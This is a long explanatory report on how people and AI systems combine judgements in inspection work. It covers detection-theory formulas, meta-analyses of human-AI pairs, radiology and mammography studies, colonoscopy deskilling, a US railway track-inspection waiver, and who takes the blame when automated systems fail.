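Yes-or-no rules waste information, because a hesitant flag counts as much as a confident one. A pair does better if both members report how strong their evidence is and someone combines the two reports correctly. The best d′ they can reach is

ideal d′ = √(d′person² + d′machine²)

In the invented example, this is about 3.66. At the machine's hit rate of 90%, such a pair would raise about 86 false alarms, compared with 792 for the machine alone.

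The formula assumes that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width and that the two members' errors are unrelated. It also assumes that whoever combines the evidence gives each member a weight in proportion to its d′. If the random errors in the evidence have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

ideal d′ = √[(d′person² + d′machine² − 2ρ × d′person × d′machine) ÷ (1 − ρ²)]

With a correlation of 0.5, the ideal d′ in the example falls from 3.66 to about 2.99. The machine alone has 2.69, so the correlation removes roughly two-thirds of the possible gain.

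A weak partner also adds little. If the machine's d′ were 1, combining its judgments perfectly with the person's would give a d′ of only 2.68, compared with 2.49 for the person alone, even if their errors were unrelated. The gains are largest when the person and the machine are about equally good and make different mistakes.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of earlier experiments to compare human-AI pairs with the better of the two working alone. It includes only peer-reviewed experiments, published in English between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Each paper also had to give enough detail to calculate how much the results varied. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, covering 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

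The table gives the average differences in standard deviations. A positive number means that the pair did better.

| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, in tasks with a fixed set of answers | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, in tasks that involve creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
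| Same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Pairs of a person and a machine usually beat the person alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs did better on creative tasks than on tasks with fixed answers, although only 34 comparisons involved creative tasks and the average gain over the better member could be zero. Inspection normally has a fixed set of answers, so it belongs to the group with worse results.

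Whether a person and an AI together beat the better of the two depended largely on which was stronger. One research team used the same experimental setup for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone.

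Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. A simpler possibility is that people tend to keep their first answer. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so this habit would help when the person is usually right and lower accuracy when the AI is usually right. People who can't tell good advice from bad may need training, whereas people who seldom change their minds may do better under a rule that combines their verdicts with the AI's.

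Both main averages may be somewhat off. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which the pair beats the person alone, so the gain of 0.64 is probably too high. They found no such signs in the comparison with the better member, but that comparison uses whichever member scored higher in the experiment. The higher of two imprecise scores tends to be slightly inflated by luck, so the loss of 0.23 may be a little too large.

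The results also varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular factory. Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, but with so few results, the true effect could easily be negative.

### Practice and feedback

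Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn how good the AI was. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 74 papers. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and it never told participants the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 included conditions that gave participants the right answer after each case.

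Pairs that received feedback did slightly better on average than their better member (+0.12), while pairs without feedback did slightly worse (−0.17). The evidence for a real difference was weak, but it was stronger where the AI also explained its verdicts. There, pairs averaged +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. People can use an explanation to work out when the AI tends to go wrong, but they may need to see some right answers first.

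However, none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies could account for these results. The favourable result for combining explanations with feedback comes from only 24 comparisons, and their average is not clearly above zero. In three studies with detailed data, participants learned to follow a better AI over time, but only when the task gave them useful clues about when to trust it.

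Feedback is harder to provide in real inspection because missed defects are rarely discovered, and feedback could also make the low-prevalence effect worse. Practice on a set of known cases, many of them defective, would avoid both problems and let inspectors learn which defects the machine misses.

### Screeners compared with the ideal

The meta-analysis compares each human-machine pair with its better member, but not with the best the pair could have done. Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022) made the second comparison in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*. Participants looked for knives in X-ray images, with and without an aid that was right 93% of the time. The researchers checked which of several statistical models best predicted how well participants did with the aid.

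The least efficient model considered was the best match. In that model, the person follows the aid half the time and otherwise relies on their own judgement. Three experiments gave similar results, although they varied conditions such as the timing of the aid's verdict and how common knives were.

Applied to the invented example, this model gives 15 misses and about 644 false alarms, exactly halfway between the person and the machine. Such a pair can never beat its better member, however misses are weighted against false alarms. Its d′ is about 2.55, compared with an ideal of 3.66. People benefited from the aid about as much as if they had chosen at random between their own judgment and the aid's, though they probably don't decide that way.

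*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) describes an experiment in which the aid gave an estimate of its certainty as well as a yes-or-no verdict. Even with this extra information, and although the aid had a d′ of 3, people used it about as poorly as the least efficient models predicted. Pairs of people came much closer to the best result possible from combining their judgements. People can evidently combine two judgements fairly well, so difficulty weighing evidence can't entirely explain their poor results with machines, and they mostly gave the machine too little weight.

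*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports similarly inefficient results when people matched faces instead of searching for hidden objects.

Berger, Burton and colleagues describe team gains as well documented when researchers use a statistical formula to combine independent human and machine judgements. This fits Meehl's finding that formulas combine evidence at least as well as professionals do. Having a third judge settle disagreements between independent verdicts rests on the same idea. A person and a machine together often have enough information to beat the better of the two, but the gain disappears when the person has to combine the judgements.

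### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023 and since revised), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied how professionals combine the two kinds of evidence. In their experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from Stanford's health system. For some cases they also saw an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI's estimate was based only on the X-ray. The researchers took the averaged opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer.

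Accuracy here means the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition gets a higher score than one without it. The AI's accuracy was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Combining the AI's estimate with a radiologist's in the best possible way would have raised accuracy to 0.88. The possible gain was modest, partly because both estimates relied on the same X-ray.

On average, seeing the AI's estimates brought the radiologists' own estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but no closer to the specialists' answer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%. About half the radiologists did better with the AI and about half did worse.

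The average combines opposite effects. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, but did harm when it was unsure, and when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes together best explained this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it would have deserved if it had all been new to them. They also treated it as new, though much of it came from an X-ray they had already studied.

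Giving good evidence too little weight is no worse than ignoring it, but counting the same evidence twice can be. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and decides that it is harmless. The AI then gives a 30% chance of disease because of the same shadow. The radiologist takes this as a second warning and raises their estimate, although they have learned nothing new. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

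The researchers worked out who should decide each case, assuming that a radiologist's time cost $10 per patient. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI alone should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. A hospital would therefore do better to divide the cases between radiologists and the AI than to show radiologists the AI's estimate for every case.

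That conclusion assumes that radiologists would read their share of the cases as they did in the experiment, but the study of withheld advice gives some reason to doubt this. The standard of truth also puts the AI at a disadvantage, because the researchers would have counted a correct finding by the AI as wrong if the specialists had overlooked it.

### When the machine does better alone

Counting evidence twice does more damage as the machine improves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when this damage outweighs what the person contributes. Its model covers someone estimating a quantity, such as the depth of a crack. It measures evidence quality by precision, which is higher when the evidence is less noisy.

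Let B be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, P that of the person's evidence and M that of the machine's. Let λ be the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. The person knows how good each source is but wrongly treats them as independent. With T = B + P + M, the average squared errors are:

- person alone: 1 ÷ (B + P)
- machine alone: 1 ÷ (B + M)
- the two together: 1 ÷ T + 2λM ÷ T²

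Leaving the person out loses the person's evidence, which raises the error from 1 ÷ T to 1 ÷ (B + M). Keeping the person adds the last term, 2λM ÷ T², which is the penalty for the overlap. The machine does better alone when the penalty is larger than the loss, which simplifies to

2λM × (B + M) > P × T

As the machine improves, the left side grows roughly with the square of M, while the right side grows only in proportion to M. If there is any overlap, a machine that keeps gathering evidence from the same pool will therefore eventually pass the threshold. The person's evidence matters less as the machine comes to have more of it already.

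The table gives examples in which the person's evidence is as precise as the background knowledge (B = P = 1).

| Share of the machine's evidence that the person already has | Machine's precision at which the pair is best | Machine's precision above which it is best alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | up to 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 25% | up to 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 50% | up to 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 67% | 0.67 to 1.1 | 1.1 |
| More than 75% | never | 1 |

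When the overlap is above 50%, a weak machine makes the person perform worse. At 67%, the person does better alone than with a machine whose precision is below 0.67. Above 75%, the better of the two always does better alone than the pair does.

A person who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse than the machine alone. The threshold exists only because the person fails to do this, so training or a better display could raise it. Amin and colleagues also suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap. In a factory, that could mean training the software mainly on cracks that inspectors had missed.

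The numbers in the table are not a guide for any particular workplace. The model assumes that the person gives the machine full weight, whereas the radiologists gave it about a quarter. Underweighting reduces the double counting but makes poor use of a good machine, so the pair can still do worse than the machine alone. The model also assumes that errors of the same size are equally bad in either direction, which is seldom true in inspection.

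### Trained inspectors and newer machines

Many of the experiments in the meta-analysis used students or people recruited online, who had no experience of the task and little at stake. Trained inspectors are more likely to outperform the machine, and pairs did well when the person was better than the machine. But training alone doesn't seem to be enough. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, and the professionals in Agarwal's experiment gained nothing on average. Airport screeners found fewer bombs than their software had flagged. At Siemens, the workers with heatmaps beat the machine, but by less than one percentage point.

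The large mammography trials look more encouraging. MASAI and AITIC show that software can improve a screening programme, but they compared radiologists with and without software, so they don't show whether radiologists using software do better than the software would alone.

Newer machines could change the results in either direction. The meta-analysis covers studies only up to June 2023, and the AI in the radiology experiment dates from 2019. A more accurate machine should raise the performance of the pair. But it will also more often be better than the person, and pairs fell furthest short of their better member when that member was the machine. An employer's results could therefore improve with each new version of the software while the case for keeping a person in every decision weakens.

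Many of the experiments also measured only overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that keeping people involved may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if they lower average accuracy.

For an organisation with its own inspectors and software, the best evidence is a trial of the person, the machine and the pair. Michelle Vaccaro recommends such experiments in MIT Sloan's article because organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 90% and 93%, the trial would need about 1,350 defects for each arrangement. If 1% of items were defective, finding that many would take about 135,000 items from normal production, so most organisations would have to use a collection of known defects. Testing all three arrangements on the same items would reduce the number needed,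 as long as the inspectors didn't remember them.

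## Do the results hold in daily use?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or two, but an employer may use the same software for years. In that time, inspectors get used to the software, their skills may change, and the employer may decide it needs fewer inspectors. Mammography has the longest record of daily use, because American radiologists adopted detection software long before today's AI.

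### An early gain that disappeared

In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms. The radiologist was supposed to read the images first, then look at the places the software had marked and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

Early results were promising. *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection* (Freer and Ulissey, 2001) reported on 12,860 mammograms that radiologists read first without the software's marks and then with them. They found 41 cancers before seeing the marks and eight more afterwards, an increase of almost 20%. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. Medicare, the government insurance programme, began paying extra for the software, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for about three-quarters of the screening mammograms that Medicare covered.

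One weakness of the study is that a radiologist who knows the software will check the images may read them less carefully the first time. Without the software, the radiologist might therefore have found some of the eight extra cancers.

Two large studies later examined ordinary practice. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 43 clinics and about 429,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the clinics adopted the software during that time, and the Fenton columns below show their results before and after. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it, from 2003 to 2009.

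| | Fenton: before | Fenton: after | Lehman: without | Lehman: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (hit rate) | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly passed) | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In the seven clinics, the rise in sensitivity was small enough to be chance, but the fall in specificity was not, and biopsies rose by about 20%. By a rough calculation, d′ was about 2.1 both before and after, as if the marks had only made radiologists more willing to recall women. But Fenton and colleagues' own measure, which used the radiologists' graded ratings, showed a loss of accuracy.

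Lehman and colleagues found no benefit either. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Neither study assigned the software at random, so differences between clinics or patients could explain part of these results. But neither study showed the early gain of a fifth, which should have been visible in studies this large.

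One explanation is the number of false marks. If the software put two marks on each woman's images and five women in 1,000 had cancer (roughly typical figures), a radiologist had to dismiss about 400 false marks for every cancer. Another is that radiologists relied on the software and paid less attention to areas without a mark. Some may also have looked at the marks first, against the instructions. Inexperience with the software could have contributed to Fenton's results, but it is a poor explanation for Lehman's, which came years later.

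This history shows that a gain measured while radiologists try out a system may disappear once they use it every day. Newer software did much better in the randomised MASAI trial, so detection software doesn't have to fail.

### Doctors without their software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can outline possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) looked at what happened to doctors' own skill at four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The centres then used it for some colonoscopies and not for others, depending on the date.

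The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so if the software caused the drop, it did so quickly.

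The main objection is that the study had no group of doctors who went without AI throughout, so it can't separate the effect of the software from changes in patients or working conditions. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Doctors may have searched less carefully because they were busier.

The results with AI also raise doubts about whether lost skill explains the whole drop in detection. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a higher share than without it in the same months but lower than before it was introduced. Since this kind of software usually raises detection in trials, something besides lost skill may have lowered detection in the later period, both with and without AI. For example, fewer of the patients may have had adenomas. The study is a good reason to test for lost skill elsewhere, but it is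 weak evidence of how large the loss is.

### What a single session leaves out

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) describe what a better test would have to measure. They compare people who have different histories with the software but decide at the same point in time. The hit rates below are invented.

| History with the software | Hit rate in month six |
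|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Gets it for the first time in month six | 88% |
| Has had it throughout | 84% |
| Had it until month six, then loses it | 74% |

The immediate effect is the gain for someone who has just received the software, here 8 points. The habituation effect is the difference between a regular user and a new one, here −4 points. Adding them gives the overall effect of having the software all along:

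overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect = 8 − 4 = 4 points

The skilling effect is the difference in performance between someone who has just lost the software and someone who never had it. Here it is −6 points, a loss of skill. It could be positive if people learn from the software.

A one-session experiment measures roughly the immediate effect, because everyone in it is a new user. In this example, it would show twice the benefit the employer will see after six months. A single session could also make useful software look harmful, if people start badly and then learn when to trust it.

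A longer trial can still mislead if it gives the same people advice on some cases and not on others. If using the software for half the cases changed inspectors' habits and skills as much as in the table, their hit rate would be 84% with advice and 74% without it. The trial would show a gain of 10 points, although introducing the software had raised the hit rate by only 4. Of 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over time.

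Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have the software, some never do, some start using it at different times and some stop at different times. A trial with five time periods would need at least ten people, one for each pattern, and far more to give precise results. Where there are few inspectors, they suggest simply comparing people who always have the software with people who never do. That would show whether the software helps overall, but not whether people's own skills are fading.

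Their method assumes that the software stays the same during the trial and that colleagues don't influence one another, which may not be true in a real workplace. It also leaves out changes in staffing. For example, an employer that trusts the machine may schedule fewer human inspections, as several American freight railroads began doing in 2026.

### What machines and people find on a railway

A track geometry measurement system uses lasers and other sensors on a special rail car or an ordinary train. It measures the distance between the rails and checks whether they run straight and level and whether one is higher than the other. US rules divide track into classes with different speed limits, and a geometry defect is a reading outside the range allowed for the track's class. The system measures the track under the weight of the train, which an inspector on foot can't do.

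Inspectors who walk the track or ride over it in a truck also look for rotten ties (the beams under the rails), loose fasteners, damaged switches, poor drainage and fallen trees. Both sides accept that automated systems aren't designed to detect most of what inspectors look for. BMWED, the track workers' union, says this is true of 74% of defects, and SMART-TD (2025), a union that represents train crews, says it is true of 73% of the types of defect that cause derailments. Neither figure measures how many derailments the undetected defects cause.

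Norfolk Southern (2025) replies that many other defects leave signs in the geometry, because rails shift when a tie rots or the ground beneath them softens. It says it also has X-ray equipment for finding decay inside ties, and that the signal system detects most broken rails. In an 18-month test on about 1,000 miles of its track, inspectors on required visual inspections found no broken rails. But there were only a few to find, and for 15 of the 18 months the inspectors made fewer visits than the rules normally require.

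A derailment in Toronto shows why it is hard to replace either kind of inspection with the other. On 2 February 2026, a GO Transit commuter train derailed outside Union Station. According to the transit agency's report, summarised in CityNews' *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (2026), screws on nine ties in a row were loose, missing or worn, and the rail had shifted by about 3.5 centimetres. Fasteners are among the parts that the unions say need a human inspector, but the report concluded that visual inspection cannot reliably show how firmly a screw still holds. The agency measured the track's geometry only once a year, and the train derailed before the next test was due.

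### The waiver of December 2025

Federal rules require visual inspection of most busy track twice a week. In April 2025, the Association of American Railroads asked to cut inspections to twice a month on lines with monthly geometry measurement. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request on 5 December, for five years. In the table, a "severe" defect is one that would require lowering the speed limit by two or more classes.

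| | Railroads' request | Waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Geometry measurement | Monthly | Monthly |
| Most geometry defects allowed per 100 miles tested | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Most severe geometry defects allowed per 100 miles tested | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| If a railroad exceeds a limit | Normal inspections resume after two months | Normal inspections resume the next week |
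| Time to act on a defect | 72 hours, or 48 if severe | 24 hours, or at once if severe |

The waiver's 24-hour limit in the last row is less strict than it looks. The 24 hours start only when a trained employee has reviewed the data and confirmed the defect, whereas the railroads wanted their 72 hours to run from the test itself. The employee must do this review promptly, but the waiver sets no deadline for it.

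The waiver removes one of the two weekly visual inspections. The special inspections required after storms, floods and fires continue, and the railroads did not ask to skip them.

Railroads must check every geometry defect on site and report each month on derailments, missed inspections and the defects that people and machines found. They must also tell the regulator about any derailment on these lines within 24 hours. The regulator can suspend the waiver and will decide after the first year whether to allow further cuts.

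These checks should catch most of the machine's false alarms but few of its misses. Where the machine reports nothing, a person inspects the track once a week instead of twice. The limits in the table apply only to geometry defects that the machine found, so a railroad could stay within them while loose fasteners and rotten ties became more common.

### Who is using it

Union Pacific began operating under the waiver on 29 March 2026 and BNSF on 5 April. CSX planned to follow on 1 July with about 4,500 miles of track, including most of its busy East Coast route. BMWED calculated that the waiver would then cover nearly a third of the largest US railroads' track.

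CSX grouped all 40 of its sections together to calculate defect rates, according to BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026). The group's average can hide a bad stretch. If the sections were the same length and 39 of them had 1 defect per 100 miles, the last could have 40 and the average would still be just under 2.0. But the single group exposes CSX to a greater penalty, because exceeding the limit would bring back twice-weekly inspections on all 40 sections.

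Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on 2 August. Four trains derailed just west of the city in 2026, two of them after that date. But the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports that the company says it has not reduced visual inspections there and uses automated inspection only as an addition. If so, neither these derailments nor a year without any would show whether replacing human inspections is safe. The Federal Railroad Administration says that a railroad that keeps all its visual inspections can't use its data to argue that fewer would be enough.

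### The 90% claim

In a statement quoted by FreightWaves, the railroads' association says automated inspection has "in some cases" reduced geometry defects by 90%, but it doesn't identify the cases. Gordon (2025), in *TGMS Waiver Petition*, reports a similar fall of 92% on the lines in earlier test programmes, from 3.08 geometry defects per 100 miles before the programmes to 0.24 over their life.

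A large fall in defect counts is plausible, since a railroad that frequently measures its track can repair it before it goes out of bounds. However, the counts can also fall without repairs, because lowering the speed limit puts the track in a class with looser bounds, where the same reading may no longer count as a defect. The regulator encourages lower speed limits as a precaution but forbids railroads to impose them just before a test and lift them afterwards without doing any work.

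Even if repairs explain the whole fall, the fall still supports more measurement, which the unions also want. BMWED's president, Tony Cardwell, objects to the claim that his union opposes the technology (*BMWED-IBT President Tony Cardwell Statement on Automated Track Inspection (ATI) Waiver Decision*, 2025). The dispute is over whether the second weekly visual inspection still prevents accidents once a railroad measures its track every month.

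Norfolk Southern's test addresses that question more directly. The company measured the track's geometry at least three times a month throughout the test while reducing the required visual inspections in stages.

| Norfolk Southern test | First 3 months | Next 3 months | Last 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required visual inspections | Twice a week | Once a week | Twice a month |
| Geometry defects per 100 miles | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
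| Share of defects found at switches and crossings | 75% | 81% | 89% |

With three measurements a month, the defect rates correspond to only about 10, 4 and 8 defects in the three periods. The test also had no comparison line where visual inspections stayed the same, so the improvement might have been as large or larger without the cuts.

Norfolk Southern takes the last row as a sign that inspectors spent the time they saved on switches and crossings, which need close attention. But that share would also rise if inspectors found fewer defects elsewhere because they went there less often.

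The company's best evidence comes from the regulator, whose own inspectors found fewer visible defects as the test went on. These inspectors did not depend on the company's reduced schedule, so they should have noticed if neglected defects were accumulating. Still, the regulator concluded cautiously that the test programmes as a whole had shown "potential safety benefits" from automated measurement and that more data would allow a fuller assessment. Several of the railroads in those programmes had never cut visual inspections below the normal requirement.

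### Two sets of counts

Both sides also cite how many defects each method finds. Gordon quotes a court's summary of the regulator's findings that automated inspection at BNSF identified 200 defects for every one found by eye. BMWED reports that in the first month of reduced inspections on BNSF's southern lines, people found 2,560 defects and machines found 157, a ratio of about 16 to one.

The ratios probably differ so much because they count different things. The court was discussing equipment that measures geometry, whereas the union's total includes every kind of defect. CSX's figures for April 2026, before it reduced inspections, show more clearly that each method found many defects the other did not. Inspectors found 252 defects, none of them in the geometry, while the machines found 60 geometry defects.

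According to BMWED, employees who checked the 60 flagged defects could not find about a third of them. Some were probably false alarms, but others may have been places where the rails move only under a train's weight. Even if all the ones they could not find were false alarms, about two in three flags would have been correct, a much better rate than airport screeners get from their software.

Inspectors do find some geometry defects. In the records that BNSF filed when it joined the programme, inspectors had found 156, including at least 42 severe ones, while the machines had found 10 severe ones. The union also says that inspectors often found defects days or weeks after a machine had passed. The machine would have missed those defects only if they were already there when it passed and were of a kind it could measure.

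The unions also object that the railroads never needed a waiver to use the machines. In *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* (Lassen, 2025), SMART-TD's Jared Cassity calls the waiver a business decision to reduce manpower. Norfolk Southern says it would gain capacity, because trains can't use a track while inspectors are driving along it. It estimates that going from twice-weekly to twice-monthly inspections would make room for about 8 to 18 more trains a month on a single-track line. This commercial motive is a reason to want someone other than the railroads to check the safety claims, though it doesn't make those claims wrong.

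Congress may settle the matter before there is enough data to do so. In May 2026, a House committee adopted an amendment that would write twice-weekly visual inspections into law, with geometry measurement as an addition to them, according to BMWED (2026). APTA's *H.R. 8870, The BUILD America 250 Act Public Transportation Amendments Adopted* (2026) records that the committee approved the bill containing the amendment by 62 votes to 2.

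### Data that would settle the railway dispute

The most important outcome is the number of derailments caused by track defects, relative to traffic. The regulator would need to compare lines under the waiver with similar lines that kept both weekly inspections. A comparison with earlier years alone could mislead, because derailment rates change for other reasons. According to a letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2025), the freight derailment rate fell by 18% in 2024, before the waiver existed.

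Derailments are too rare to show quickly whether the results hold. Assume the lines under the waiver would normally have 30 track-caused derailments a year. Even if the regulator knew the normal rate exactly, it would have to monitor the lines for nearly seven years, long enough to expect about 200 derailments, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase. The waiver lasts five years. The regulator's planned review after one year could detect a disaster but not a moderate increase. Accident data are also released with a delay. Under the Federal Railroad Administration's *Data Release Schedule* (2023), the data for July 2026 were not due until 1 October.

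Counting serious defects would give an answer sooner, provided the inspectors don't work for the railroads. Federal inspectors could walk randomly chosen stretches of track, some under the waiver and some not, and record every serious defect of any type. For each defect, they could then check when a person or a machine had last inspected the spot and whether either had reported it. This would measure missed defects directly, which the railroads' monthly counts can't do.

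Ideally, the regulator would also assign lines to inspection schedules at random, because railroads now choose their own lines and may pick the ones in the best condition. Four groups of lines would be enough, combining one or two visual inspections a week with geometry measurement either monthly or on the usual schedule. If defects and derailments on the lines measured monthly were just as rare with one visual inspection a week as with two, the railroads would be right that the second is unnecessary, but fewer defects and derailments with two would support the unions' case for keeping it.

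The regulator should also collect the number of inspectors and the miles each one covers. The railroads say that fewer routine inspections will free people to examine trouble spots, but a railroad could instead give each inspector more track. An overworked inspector may not have time to stop, as at Joplin. The monthly reports must state where each visual inspection began and ended and why it was done, but the waiver doesn't require railroads to report how many inspectors they employ or how long the inspectors spent looking.

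## Who answers for the error?

If a train derails at a spot that an inspector would once have checked, the inspector, the railroad and the maker of the measuring equipment may all blame one another. Whoever is blamed may not be the one who could have prevented the error or who has to pay for the harm. At Joplin, the inspector drove over the defects without stopping, but the railroad could have given him less track to cover.

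The table compares the four designs when a defect gets through. "Employer" includes hospitals, airports and public agencies. Employers usually have to pay compensation for harm caused by their employees' carelessness, and manufacturers for harm caused by their defective products. The details vary by country, so the last column gives only the usual starting point.

| Design | Who is likely to get the blame | Who else could have prevented the error | Who probably pays |
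|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | The inspector | The employer, by allowing more time or training | The employer |
| Advisory | The inspector, who had the final say | The maker, through better software or a clearer display; the employer, as above | The employer, which may try to recover money from the maker |
| Automated | The employer or the maker | The employer, by testing and auditing the machine | The maker if the machine was defective, the employer if it used the machine carelessly |
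| Divided | The inspector for cases people saw, the employer or maker for the rest | Whoever chose the cut-off | As above, depending on who handled the case |

Whoever chose the cut-off is easy to overlook in a divided design. Suppose a clinic raises the cut-off to save labour, and the software then clears a scan that shows cancer. No radiologist saw the scan, and the software may have worked as its maker promised.

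### The case for a human decision-maker

Supporters of human decisions argue that someone must be able to answer for a mistake. A court can question an inspector and an employer can retrain one, while a machine has no duty to explain its decisions and faces no consequences for them. People harmed by an inspector's decision also know whom to approach. An inspector who expects to answer for mistakes has a reason to check carefully.

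For decades, US aviation regulation has made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) notes that courts have consistently upheld this rule, even though the autopilot now does most of the flying.

The argument that accountability makes people check more carefully has weak support, since telling airline pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference in the simulator experiment. It is also unfair to hold someone responsible for an error they had little chance of preventing.

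### Operators who absorb the blame

Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also kept the reactor running even though they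 knew about problems with a clogged filter, which helped start the accident.

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and one pilot had raised the nose until the wings lost lift. The stall warning stopped when the nose was so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

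Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the autopilot has still worked correctly, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. Inspection software could produce the same result. If its maker promises a hit rate of 90%, a missed crack may be one of the expected 10%, but the inspector who also missed it has no such allowance.

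In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a television show. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

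Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and investigators blamed its software. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The accidents also became public only after months of inquiry, so reporters already had an explanation that didn't depend on the technicians.

By this reasoning, advisory inspection is likely to produce moral crumple zones. The inspector had the scan or X-ray image on the screen, and the tumour or knife may look obvious once everyone knows where it is.

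One reply is that the operators in these cases did make serious mistakes. The Uber driver, for example, was supposed to watch the road. Elish accepts that operators contributed, and she notes that automation has made flying much safer overall, but she objects to explanations that consider only the operator. Her examples show that this can happen, but not how often. She is also writing about public blame rather than legal liability, and an inspector who is publicly blamed may not have to pay compensation.

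Another reply is that employers should give inspectors more control instead of removing their responsibility. An inspector who has time to search the whole image, can see why the software raised an alarm and can stop the line is in a much better position than the operators at Three Mile Island.

### Rules that make a flawed tool acceptable

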